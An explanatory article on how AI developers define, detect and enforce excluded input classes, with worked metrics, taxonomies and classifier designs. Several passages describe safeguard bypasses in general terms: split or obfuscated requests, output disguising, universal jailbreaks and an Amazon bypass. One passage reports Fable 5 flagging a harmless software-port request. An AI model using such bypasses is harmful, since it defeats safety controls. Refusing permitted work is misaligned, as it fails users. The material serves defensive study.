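# Excluding classes of input from an AI model's deployment: how the excluded region is defined, detected, enforced and audited

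## What it means to exclude inputs, and how exclusion is measured

Excluding inputs means releasing an AI model for most requests while keeping it from handling certain kinds. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then the most capable model it had offered to the general public. A separate system detected most questions about biology and chemistry, and an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered them instead of Fable 5.

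A developer divides the set X of everything users might send into a permitted part and an excluded class, E. A gate, written as a function g, then gives each input x either a 1 (the model may handle it) or a 0 (it is stopped). The gate can be a written rule, a classifier (usually a smaller AI system that sorts inputs into categories), a threshold on the model's confidence, or the model itself, if it has been trained to decline.

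A perfect gate would give 0 to every input in E and 1 to every other input. Real gates fall short because E is defined by what the developer intends or has written down, while g must be computed from the incoming text. Leakage occurs when an excluded input gets a 1 and the model handles it, and a false block occurs when a permitted input gets a 0. Most of the difficulty is in keeping both errors rare at the same time.

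An input can include more than the user's message. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a help page for Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1, the checks cover everything the model reads, including stored memory, files and web search results. Text the user never typed can therefore trigger a block, and a request that passes in a new conversation may be blocked in an old one.

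### Three reasons for excluding a class

The simplest reason to exclude inputs is that the model does badly on some of them. One example is identifying a molecule from its mass spectrum. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) starts from the premise that no identification is often better than a wrong one. Doubtful cases can go to an expert.

A developer may also exclude a class of input because the model handles it well and its correct answers could cause harm. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. Anthropic judged that the model could give someone developing a biological weapon help that they could not find elsewhere.

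The remaining reason for excluding a class is that nobody has tested the model on it, or that the developer has not authorised that use. Makers of automated vehicles handle untested conditions by listing those in which a system may drive, called its "operational design domain". For unauthorised use, the nearest examples on Anthropic's help page are distillation (using one model's outputs to train another) and a narrow set of tasks in building frontier language models. This category overlaps with safety, because Anthropic also objects to distillation on the grounds that the copied abilities could reach the public without safeguards.

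These distinctions determine what kind of signal a gate can use. If the problem is unreliability, the model's own confidence is a reasonable signal to try, because it carries information about error. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose, before attempting a question, whether to solve it or delegate it to a stronger system. Models not trained for this task tended to overestimate their ability. On maths questions, one small model (Qwen3-4B) scored 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1 that averages performance over the two choices, and reinforcement learning raised its score to 0.80. A cruder signal, the agreement among five sampled answers, reached 0.78 without any such training, but it requires generating the answers first.

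Confidence thresholds don't help with dangerous capability. Before the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic tested the same underlying model on predicting how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a step in designing gene therapies that could also be used to design dangerous viruses. Models of this class beat specialised protein models at the task without being explicitly trained for it. The model may well be confident and right on such a request, so a confidence threshold would let the request through. Such a gate could be worse than useless, because it would block harmless questions that are hard for the model and allow dangerous ones that are easy for it. The gate has to be based on the subject of the request and how the answer could be used.

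A model's confidence is also a poor guide to whether an input is untested or unauthorised. A model can be confident about a kind of input that nobody has tested, and testing would show whether that confidence is justified. Whether an input is authorised depends on the developer's decisions, which the model's uncertainty does not measure.

The reason for excluding an input also determines where it should go instead. Yang and colleagues send hard questions to a stronger model, which makes sense if the concern is that the original model will answer incorrectly. Anthropic sends biology questions to a weaker model, and this makes sense only if the concern is that the original model is too capable.

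The reason for an exclusion also affects how people behave towards the gate. Someone with a maths problem the model can't solve has no motive to disguise it, but someone seeking help with a weapon does, and Anthropic expects sophisticated actors to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. A gate's success on undisguised test examples is therefore decent evidence of how well it excludes problems beyond the model's ability, but much weaker evidence of how well it excludes dangerous requests.

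### Counting what a gate does

An example illustrates the basic measures. Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 belong to the excluded class. The gate catches 99% of the excluded requests and wrongly stops 2% of the permitted ones.

| | Gate stops it | Gate passes it | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Excluded requests | 990 (caught) | 10 (leakage) | 1,000 |
| Permitted requests | 19,980 (false blocks) | 979,020 | 999,000 |
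| Total | 20,970 | 979,030 | 1,000,000 |

The base rate is the share of all traffic that belongs to the excluded class, here 0.1%. Recall is the share of excluded requests that the gate catches, here 990 out of 1,000, or 99%. The false-block rate is the share of permitted requests that the gate stops, here 19,980 out of 999,000, or 2%. Precision is the share of stopped requests that belong to the excluded class, here 990 out of 20,970, or 4.7%. Even with high recall and a low false-block rate, this gate is wrong about more than 95% of the requests it stops.

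Overall accuracy is a bad measure of how well a gate excludes inputs. The gate in the table sorts 98.0% of requests correctly, but a gate that let every request through would sort 99.9% correctly without catching any that should be excluded.

Two more measures come from selective prediction, the study of systems that may abstain from answering. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) gives the usual definitions. Coverage is the probability that the system answers an input, P(g(x) = 1). Selective risk is the average loss on the inputs it answers, E[ℓ(f(x), y) | g(x) = 1], where f(x) is the model's answer, y is the right answer, and the loss ℓ measures how bad the difference is. If each wrong answer counts as 1 and each right answer as 0, selective risk is the error rate among answered inputs.

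If the model answers everything that the gate passes, coverage in the example is 979,030 out of a million, or 97.9%. Selective risk depends on how well the model answers, which the table doesn't show. If 9,790 of the 979,030 answers were wrong, selective risk would be 1%. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) formally states the usual aim, which is to get as much coverage as possible while holding risk to a target, or the lowest risk at sufficient coverage.

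Selective risk can mislead when applied to dangerous capabilities. If the loss counts only wrong answers, a correct answer to a weapons question that gets through adds nothing to the selective risk, and a more accurate model appears safer. The loss must instead count the handling of an excluded input as the failure. On that definition, the selective risk in the example is 10 out of 979,030, or about 0.001%. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on what those ten answers made possible.

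### Why most stopped requests are harmless

The low precision comes from the base rate, since permitted requests outnumber excluded ones by 999 to 1. The gate is about fifty times more likely to stop an excluded request than a permitted one, because its recall is 0.99 and its false-block rate is 0.02. The odds that a stopped request is truly excluded equal the odds before screening multiplied by the ratio of recall to the false-block rate, which gives 1/999 × 0.99/0.02, or roughly 1 to 20.

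The same gate would have a precision of about 50% if 2% of requests belonged to the excluded class, and about 81% if 8% did. To reach 50% at the original base rate of 0.1%, with recall unchanged, the developer would have to cut the false-block rate from 2% to just under 0.1%.

People commit the base-rate fallacy when they quote a detector's headline performance and forget how rare its target is. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models foresee unethical actions, avoids this by computing precision at an assumed base rate of 8%. It requires a monitor to miss no more than a quarter of the bad cases and to be right in at least 70% of its warnings. None of the models tested met both requirements, even though an 8% base rate makes high precision easier to achieve than the rate in the example above.

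Measurements on real detectors show a similar pattern. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested language models as checkers of the citations in research papers. With 2% of citations bad, about 24 of every 25 that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 flagged were false alarms. The model was only about twice as likely to flag a bad citation as a sound one, which makes it a far weaker gate than the one in the table. Two DeepSeek models caught at least 89% of the bad citations, which is easy for a gate that stops nearly everything, but they flagged so many sound ones that their precision was below 3%.

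*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested detectors of AI agents that an attacker had taken over. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning that a randomly chosen attack would get a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless run about 88% of the time. When attacks made up 2% of runs and the threshold was set to catch 80% of them, the detector raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. When attacks made up 0.1% of runs, only 0.4% of its alerts were real attacks, or about one in 250.

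The detector's precision also depended on the mix of harmless traffic. At 2% prevalence, it was 11.7% against plainly benign runs but 3.9% against "hard negatives", harmless cases that are difficult to tell from attacks. A false-block rate of 2% is thus an average that depends on who is using the system. Suppose 3% of the permitted requests in the example touch on biology, and every false block falls on them. Then about two in three of those requests would be blocked, and none of the other permitted requests would be.

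Such an average poorly describes the experience of Rob Patro, who maintains a widely used program for analysing gene activity. *Fable is not a useful model* (Patro, 2026) recounts that he asked Fable 5 to plan how to rewrite the program in another programming language. Although this was a software engineering task that involved genomics only because of what the program does, Fable 5 immediately raised a safety flag and offered to send the request to Opus 4.8.

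Developers do not always count false blocks the same way, either. Some false blocks are deliberate, because a developer may block a band of probably harmless inputs, called a safety margin, to miss fewer excluded ones. Anthropic's August 2026 post on biology counts harmless requests inside this margin as false positives. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published a few weeks later, applies the term to uses "the classifier is not intended to block", which would leave out harmless requests blocked deliberately. The 19,980 in the table includes every harmless request that the gate stops, whether or not the developer meant to block it.

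Whether twenty false blocks for each correct one is too many depends on what follows a block. A developer worried about weapons might readily accept that ratio if another model answers the blocked request, only somewhat less well. The same ratio could make the scheme unworkable if a person must read every blocked request or if blocked users lose their accounts.

The example also makes measurement look easier than it is, because it gives the number of excluded requests, which nobody knows in a real deployment. The developer would see 20,970 stopped requests and 979,030 unflagged ones, without knowing that ten of the unflagged requests should have been stopped. A reviewer who read 1,000 unflagged requests at random would have about a 1% chance of finding any of the ten. Developers therefore have to estimate recall on test sets, and it can fall from one set to the next. In the study of hijacked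 agents, another detector, with its threshold set for 80% recall, caught 68.2% of the attacks in the test data.

Published figures often measure less than they seem to. At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, which puts coverage, counted by session, above 95%. This figure doesn't measure recall or precision, because a gate that stopped the same share of sessions at random would produce the same number.

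### Restricting users and withholding the model

Excluding inputs is one of several ways to limit a release. Another is to restrict who can use the model. In the Fable launch, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some of the safeguards lifted, only to approved organisations. In April 2026, it had released an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, which comes close to withholding the model altogether.

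Developers can combine these methods. Anthropic planned a programme for selected biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep those for cybersecurity, so the excluded class of input would depend on who was using the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same pairing still in place in November, with one model offered in a guarded version for everyone and another version for organisations that apply.

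The main argument for excluding inputs is that the alternatives, withholding the model or restricting who can use it, are worse. Anthropic estimated that holding Fable 5 back until its safeguards were much more precise would have delayed general access by weeks or months for every user, including the great majority who never ask about biology. Restricting users requires knowing who they are, which a company may not be able to establish. According to Patro, US export controls in June 2026 barred Anthropic from serving the model to anyone who was not a US citizen. Anthropic could not verify everyone's citizenship, so it withdrew the model for all users until the government lifted the controls a couple of weeks later.

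Excluding inputs blocks access to an ability but leaves it in the model. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, compared variants of OpenAI's model with different safeguards switched on and found the underlying model highly capable in biology. With the external classifiers off, an early variant rarely refused a set of requests about evading screening, while versions with full production safeguards refused them throughout. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused them all.

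To exclude a class of inputs, a developer first has to choose the class and write down its boundary. The developer then has to build a filter that recognises inputs in the class, including ones nobody thought to list, and decide whether a stopped input gets a refusal, an answer from another model, or a person's attention. After release, the developer has to estimate how many excluded inputs still reach the model and adjust the boundary as evidence comes in.

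## Deciding which inputs to exclude and writing the boundary down

How developers look for inputs to exclude depends on what they are worried about. For dangerous capabilities, they usually build a threat model, which describes how someone could cause harm and where the AI would help. For unreliable answers, they search test results for groups of inputs on which the model often fails. For untested uses, they compare the inputs people are likely to send with those the tests covered.

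### Threat models

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a threat model for biological weapons, which the company built before releasing an agent that could browse the web and run code. OpenAI started from the harms the agent might contribute to, then asked how each could happen and which steps an attacker would have to complete. It settled on two routes to harm. The agent could help novices make or acquire a known biological threat, or help experts create, modify and deploy one. OpenAI then worked with outside specialists to map in detail how an attacker might obtain or modify a known respiratory virus.

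OpenAI calls a step "critical" if attackers cannot do without it, different kinds of attacker commonly go through it, and AI would play a central part in completing it. AI also helps with a "semi-critical" step, but some attackers could skip it. The condition about AI keeps the excluded class from growing to cover everything an attacker needs. For example, attackers need ordinary laboratory equipment, but blocking every question about it would inconvenience many harmless users and barely slow an attacker who could find the answers in a catalogue.

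A threat model covers only the routes its developers thought of. OpenAI focused on the scenarios it found most plausible, and it acknowledges that the analysis depends on assumptions about attackers' motives, resources and effort. It also had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and it applied the safeguards as a precaution.

The analysis also suggested that an attacker would have to keep questioning the model for weeks or months. This makes it harder to define the excluded class in terms of single inputs, because each question in a long series may look harmless.

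### Searching for groups of errors

A good average score can hide groups of inputs on which a model does badly. Researchers call a group of inputs that share an attribute a "slice". *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of models that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Some of these models learned to look for the chest drain that doctors insert as treatment, so they often fail on patients who don't have one. Hospitals may not record which X-rays show a drain, in which case nobody can look up the accuracy for each group.

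Slice discovery is the automated search for such groups. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, do it for language models in five steps:

1. A language model describes the skill that each test question requires, leaving out the question's specific content.
2. A second model turns each description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar skills get similar numbers.
3. A clustering algorithm splits the questions into groups with similar numbers, then splits each group again, down to single questions. At each split it tries several numbers of groups and keeps the one that separates them best. This produces a tree.
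4. Working up from the single questions, a language model writes a description of each group that covers all the groups inside it.
5. Working down from the top, a statistical test checks whether the evaluated model's accuracy in each group is significantly below a threshold, τ, that the developer has chosen.

The test in the last step calculates how often a model would score this badly if its true accuracy were τ. Suppose τ is 60% and the model answers 49 of a group's 100 questions correctly. A model with a true accuracy of 60% would do that badly only about 1.7% of the time, so the group counts as weak. Five correct answers out of ten is almost the same score, but a model with that accuracy would do that badly about 37% of the time, so it is little evidence of weakness.

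The method reports a group only if all its reasonably large subgroups also fail the test. If a model is poor at algebra overall but good at basic operations, the search continues down the tree and may narrow the weakness to abstract algebra, in which case the developer can exclude only that topic instead of all algebra.

On one mathematics benchmark, GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, scored 75.1% on counting combinations and arrangements but 49.1% on geometry problems that use trigonometry. The tree can also sort new questions. The system computes an embedding of the skill a question requires, then follows the closest group at each branch. When Zeng and colleagues sorted unseen questions this way, accuracy on those placed in weak groups was generally below the threshold, as it should be for the tree to serve as a gate.

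A low score doesn't always mean the model is at fault. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between models' answers, the method found a group of sensitive topics on which GPT-4 ranked well below much weaker models. The group contained many toxic requests, and voters tended to prefer models that complied to those that refused. A developer who excluded those topics as a weakness of GPT-4 would have misread the votes.

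The groups can also be misleading. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) points out that a random collection of wrong answers has a high error rate but probably nothing in common. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) warns that even when a group seems to have a clear theme, the model often does no worse than usual on the complete set of inputs that fit the theme. Before excluding "geometry with trigonometry", a developer should therefore test the model on new questions of that kind.

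Slice discovery also misses many weak groups. Eyuboglu and colleagues tested their method on 1,235 cases with a known weak group, and it found the group in 36% of them. They warn that such tools could give users a false sense of security. Human labels can help. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) had an algorithm choose which errors a person should check. For several groups of errors in detecting toxic comments, this approach reached competitive accuracy with 2–10% of the labels.

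Other researchers sort failures by the kind of mistake. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) uses a language model to find and name the first major error in each wrong answer. According to *The Architecture of Errors* (2026), this produced 17 categories from 83 models and 35 datasets. Categories such as a missing element or a misread concept are less useful for a gate because they describe the answer, and a gate has to act before the model produces one.

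### Comparing expected traffic with the tests

Chemical regulators use models that predict a substance's properties, such as toxicity, from its chemical structure. The *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023), guidance from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), tells assessors to spot untested inputs by comparing each new substance with those in the model's training data. They check whether its measurements fall within the same ranges and whether the training data include all its structural fragments. This matters most when a model that looks for harmful fragments finds none, because a fragment in the substance may have been missing from the training data.

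A language-model developer can do something similar by sorting a sample of expected requests and all the test questions into the same categories. Categories with many requests and few test questions are candidates for exclusion. Suppose 5% of requests will concern Portuguese tax law, but only 30 test questions do. Even if the model answers all 30 correctly, its error rate could plausibly be as high as 10%, because a model with that error rate would answer all 30 correctly about 4% of the time. To show with similar confidence that the error rate is below 1%, the developer would need about 300 test questions, all answered correctly.

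The developer can respond by running more tests or excluding the category. *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*, University of York guidance on autonomous systems, says that developers may need to restrict the stated conditions further if they cannot show that a system is safe enough under them.

### Written boundaries in driving, chemistry and medicine

Once the developer has chosen a class of input to exclude, someone has to define it in writing so that engineers can build a gate and reviewers can check it. To judge the definition, it helps to ask whether a gate can recognise the class from the input alone, whether two reviewers would put the same case on the same side of the boundary, and what happens to cases at the edge.

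For an automated vehicle, the written boundary is its operational design domain (ODD), which the engineering body SAE International defines in J3016 as the conditions in which the system is designed to work. Standardland's glossary entry *ODD* gives the example of a system for slow motorway traffic. The last column below lists possible ways for a car to check each entry.

| Entry | Permitted condition | Possible check |
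|---|---|---|
| Road type | Motorways with fully controlled access | Map and position |
| Traffic | Low speed | Speed of surrounding vehicles |
| Weather | Fair | Cameras, rain sensor, forecast |
| Road upkeep | Good lane markings, no construction | Cameras, roadworks data |

A car can therefore recognise most of these conditions from its own sensors and data. Numerical limits can prevent much of the disagreement reviewers might have about "fair" weather or "low" speed. The glossary's other example allows driving only in daylight, inside a defined area and at no more than 25 miles per hour. ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023), the international standard for describing these domains, has separate entries for rainfall, snowfall and illumination, and a clause on "objective boundaries". Under the University of York guidance, a car that reaches the edge of its domain should hand control to a human driver or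 bring itself to a state of minimum risk.

The motorway example lists what the system may do, so a condition nobody thought of is excluded by default. This is much safer than listing only what is forbidden, but it would be hard to copy for a general-purpose language model, which people value partly for handling requests its developer did not foresee.

In chemistry, a model's "applicability domain" is the range of chemical structures and predicted values within which its predictions have a given reliability. The OECD's *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004) ask for one with every model that regulators consider, on the grounds that such models inevitably work only for some structures, properties and mechanisms. Developers can add a list of substance classes for which nobody should use the model.

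Here a gate can work from the input, because the input is the chemical structure, and many software tools automatically check whether a structure is inside the domain. The OECD does not prescribe one method of drawing the domain, so two developers might draw different domains for the same model. Once a developer has stated the domain as numerical ranges and named classes, assessors should mostly agree on whether a substance is inside it.

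Under the framework, assessors should disregard a prediction for a substance clearly outside the domain unless there is a good reason to keep it, such as the impossibility of doing an experiment. If the substance is near the boundary or its position is unclear, they should consider other evidence of reliability, including how the model performs on similar substances. According to the framework, a narrower domain also generally gives better measured performance. A developer can therefore raise a model's reported accuracy by excluding more inputs, so reports should give coverage alongside any accuracy figure.

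Makers of medical devices state an intended use and a list of contraindications, which are conditions that rule a patient out. LumineticsCore, for example, is an AI system that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. Digital Diagnostics' *Indications for Use* limits it in the United States to one model of camera and to adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes but have not been diagnosed with diabetic eye disease. The contraindications include pregnancy, blurred vision and a previous diagnosis of any of several eye conditions.

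Clinicians would rarely disagree about whether a patient meets these conditions, but the photograph does not show most of them. The same image could come from a permitted patient or from a pregnant one, so staff have to ask. For borderline cases, Digital Diagnostics tells users in its European instructions to refer the patient to an eye-care provider if the system can't produce a result.

### Two taxonomies for language models

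In July 2026 Anthropic published the four categories that it uses to train Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers.

| Category | What it covers | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other destructive attacks; sabotage of physical systems such as power or medical devices; evading security software and hiding evidence; covert control of hacked machines; removing stolen data; making, changing, debugging or spreading malware; attack infrastructure; attacks on the internet's backbone | Block |
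| High-risk dual use | Hacking, penetration testing (attacking a system to test its defences), red teaming and bug bounties; breaking in, including by attacking passwords; gaining privileges, spreading through a network and staying there; writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw); escaping from virtual machines or containers; security assessments of industrial, telecoms and financial infrastructure; finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
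| Low-risk dual use | Research on people or systems from open sources; scanning public systems; dark-web research; finding flaws that other models or tools can already find; testing cryptographic protocols for research | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging and fixing simple or known flaws; moving code to safer languages; IT, network and cloud administration; setting up defences; installing patches; analysing logs, hunting for threats and responding to incidents; reverse-engineering malware; news and policy; education, certification and awareness training; disaster planning; past vulnerabilities and widely known practices | Allow; any block is probably a false positive |

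Fraud without malware, cheating in games, web scraping and general financial crime fall outside this scheme, although separate classifiers block some of them. Everything in the prohibited category benefits attackers far more than defenders. Defenders regularly use some prohibited techniques, but Anthropic blocks these anyway because they are so common in real attacks.

A year earlier, OpenAI had divided biological content into three main tiers for ChatGPT agent.

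| Tier | What it covers | Trained behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weaponization | Help associated with real bioweapons work and unlikely to have a legitimate use, such as evading the screening of DNA orders or optimising an attack | Refuse |
| High-risk dual use | Any help that meaningfully enables someone to design, modify, grow, stabilise or deploy a self-replicating biological agent, even for a vaccine or medicine | Give no detailed, actionable help |
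| Low-risk dual use | General explanations and overviews that would not directly enable laboratory work, computational research or the purchase of materials | Stay at the level of general explanation |

Both taxonomies leave some cases hard to recognise. Anthropic prohibits debugging malware but treats reverse-engineering it as benign. A user who submits a malicious program and asks why it crashes on one version of Windows could be doing either. OpenAI makes recognition easier by checking the model's answers as well as the user's messages. Its tiers depend largely on how much practical help an answer gives, which is easier to judge once the answer exists.

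Reviewers do not always agree, and words such as "meaningfully" leave room for disagreement. OpenAI had biology experts label difficult examples by hand and calibrate their judgements against each other, but it still lists "policy gray areas" as a remaining risk because experts do not fully agree on dual-use technologies.

OpenAI's tests suggest that fine distinctions are harder to draw than broad ones. A classifier that only separated biology from other subjects had a recall of 96% and a precision of 74%. The monitor that separated weaponization and high-risk dual use from the rest of biology had a recall of 84% and a precision of 65%. These figures overstate the difference because OpenAI tested the monitor on deliberately difficult cases, including attacks that an earlier version had missed.

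In borderline cases, both companies prefer to block too much. OpenAI expects its policy to err towards refusing harmless questions. Anthropic's safety margin covers much of the low-risk category, so Anthropic may still block a request that its written policy describes as being of little concern.

### A boundary that depends on other models

Anthropic wants Fable 5 to be free to find and help fix software vulnerabilities that other widely available models can find. It puts finding vulnerabilities that those models can't find in the high-risk category. Its reasoning is that blocking an ability attackers can get elsewhere gives little protection and deprives defenders of a useful tool. The rule doesn't extend to writing exploits, which Anthropic blocks separately.

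The excluded class contains the flaws that Fable 5 can find and that no other widely available model can easily find. When another capable model becomes widely available, the class can only shrink, but improving Fable 5 can enlarge it. The boundary therefore moves even if nobody edits the policy, so the developer has to keep testing other models after release.

Anthropic illustrates the moving baseline with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Under Anthropic's draft scale for rating safeguard failures, a model that revealed the flaw then would count as a severe case, assuming no other tool could find it. The same behaviour would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

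In June 2026, researchers at Amazon bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. Their report led to the US export controls that took the model offline. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit one of them, and every other model Anthropic tested could do that too. By the relative standard, the bypass added little to what other models could already do. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and accepted that it would wrongly block more routine coding requests.

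This rule makes excluded inputs hard to recognize. The request "Find the security flaws in this code" is worded the same whether the code hides an easy flaw or one that only a leading expert could spot. A gate that checks only the request can't distinguish the two cases, and the difference may not be clear until a model has analyzed the code. Reviewers could run other models on the same code afterwards, but they would still have to decide whether a rival that succeeds once in fifty attempts finds the flaw "easily".

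The rule also makes each developer's boundary depend on how cautious its competitors are. If every company followed it, one permissive release would justify all the others in allowing the same ability. That may be the right response once an ability is available elsewhere, but it means a relative boundary can't restrict an ability for long unless the other developers restrict it too.

### When the same words can be harmless or harmful

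Some requests cannot be classified as harmful or harmless by their content alone. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example "What features of viral surface proteins are recognized by human antibodies?" A researcher might ask this to choose a vaccine target, but someone else could use the same answer to alter a virus so that it escapes the immune system.

Suppose that 1,000 people send exactly this question and one of them intends harm. A gate whose only input is the text must either block all of them, including 999 harmless users, or answer all of them, including the harmful one. Better training can't help, because the messages are identical. A gate that blocked half the messages at random would have an even chance of stopping the harmful one, but would also block about half of the harmless ones.

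Defining the excluded class, E, as a set of inputs fails when the decision to exclude a request depends on the user's identity and purpose, u, as well as the input, x. If the developer wants to permit (x, u₁) but stop (x, u₂), no set of inputs contains exactly the requests to be stopped. Including x in E blocks the first request, and leaving it out allows the second.

A user could claim to work in a vaccine laboratory, but anyone can make that claim. The eye-screening system's images also leave out facts that matter, but staff can ask the patient, who has little reason to lie. Blocking only the openly harmful questions doesn't solve the problem either, because an attacker can split a harmful question into several that look ordinary, as Wybitul notes.

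Wybitul's solution is to add u to the gate's input by requiring proof, such as a biosafety certificate, before the model answers questions in sensitive categories. Anthropic likewise says that legitimate and harmful work in its high-risk category differ in who is doing the work and with what authorisation, and it blocks both until it can check. OpenAI's high-risk tier covers dangerous help regardless of intent, even when the purpose is to develop a vaccine. Reviewers can therefore apply the definition without knowing who asked, but OpenAI knowingly excludes some legitimate research.

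Excluding even a class as broad as pathogens would affect few requests overall. Wybitul estimated that 0.85% of queries to a general-purpose model concern pathogens, though the blocks would most affect the people who study them.

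## Building and tuning a classifier for inputs that can be described in advance

The simplest gate is a list. A developer who doesn't want a browsing agent (a model that operates a web browser) to use online banking can list the banks' web addresses and have ordinary software check each address before the agent loads the page. The check takes almost no computation, and a reviewer can read the list to see exactly what it excludes. Anthropic used a blocklist when it tested Fable 5 on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, presumably to stop the model from looking up the answers.

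Lists are enough when the excluded inputs carry a label that users can't easily change, such as a web address or a file type. They fail on anything missing from the list, such as the website of a bank that opened last week. A developer can exclude whole categories of site instead, but someone then has to sort new sites into the categories, and a site sorted wrongly may be wrongly blocked or let through.

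Rules about words are much less reliable. A rule that blocks every message containing "anthrax" would stop history students and fans of the heavy metal band, and it would miss anyone who described the bacterium without naming it. Trained classifiers can do better. 10a Labs, one of the outside testers Anthropic worked with, spent about 20 hours trying to get help with ransomware past safeguards like Fable 5's. It did not succeed, and found that the classifiers detected more than risky keywords.

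### From written rules to a trained classifier

Anthropic's main method, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025), starts with a "constitution", a set of written rules for what the classifier should block and what it should allow. The rules for what to allow need as much care as the rules for what to block. A rule against helping people grow dangerous viruses will block a lot of schoolwork unless another rule allows explanations of how vaccines work.

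A language model then writes example conversations, some allowed and some prohibited. Developers need these synthetic examples because real requests for help with weapons are rare. For Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic began with a collection of harmful exchanges and altered them to resemble the attacks that worried it most. It then repeatedly added new attacks produced by automated systems built to break the classifiers. It gave extra weight to long tasks that the model carries out by itself, because it judged that these make widespread abuse possible.

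Training adjusts a model, usually a small one, until it gives high scores to the excluded examples and low scores to the permitted ones. The developer then chooses the score at which the gate stops a request. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set this threshold so that their classifiers would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI instead required its biology classifier to catch at least 95% of biology content and accepted whatever precision resulted.

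Fixing the refusal rate limits the inconvenience to users but leaves the leakage unknown until it is measured. Fixing recall does the reverse, but the measured recall depends on the excluded examples in the test set, which may not resemble what attackers send. The refusal rate is easier to measure because it requires only a sample of ordinary conversations.

The next step is retraining. When Anthropic revised its biology classifier in the summer of 2026, it rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. It then produced new training data, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI starts by looking for successful attacks on social media, in its own traffic and through a programme that rewards people for reporting them. Staff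 check that they can reproduce an attack and that the safeguards missed it, then patch the system and decide whether to retrain.

Before ChatGPT agent's release, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found seven "universal" attacks, each of which worked across many harmful requests. OpenAI patched all seven. But patches can make a gate less precise. Anthropic's fix for the bypass that Amazon reported in June 2026 also blocked more harmless coding requests.

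Sharma and colleagues found that the original constitutional classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations sampled from Anthropic's chatbot. That is only about 19 extra refusals, so the true increase could plausibly be from 0.2 to 0.6 points. The classifiers also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. Cunningham and colleagues, who also work at Anthropic, say the extra refusals and computation made the system less practical to deploy.

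### Input, output, or the whole exchange

The 2025 system used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. Checking the prompt can stop a request before the model starts to answer, while checking the answer shows how much help the model gave.

Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could exploit the separation between input and output classifiers. Some attacks scattered pieces of a harmful request through a long, mostly benign text, so the prompt looked harmless. Others led the model to word its answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that checked it without the question.

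These tricks also made the model less accurate. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of the questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, but only 49% and 32.3% under two attacks of this general type. An attacker who gets past the classifier may therefore receive poor advice. Cunningham and colleagues find this only somewhat reassuring, because the gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could find another that reduces accuracy less.

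Their remedy was an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the answer together with the prompt. It checks the prompt first, then checks each new batch of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the context of the whole conversation as the model writes its answer. It can stop the answer partway through.

To test it, they asked people to find a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five questions. It worked on a question if the answer met at least half as many grading criteria as an unguarded model's answer.

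| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.87 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.89 |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.88 |

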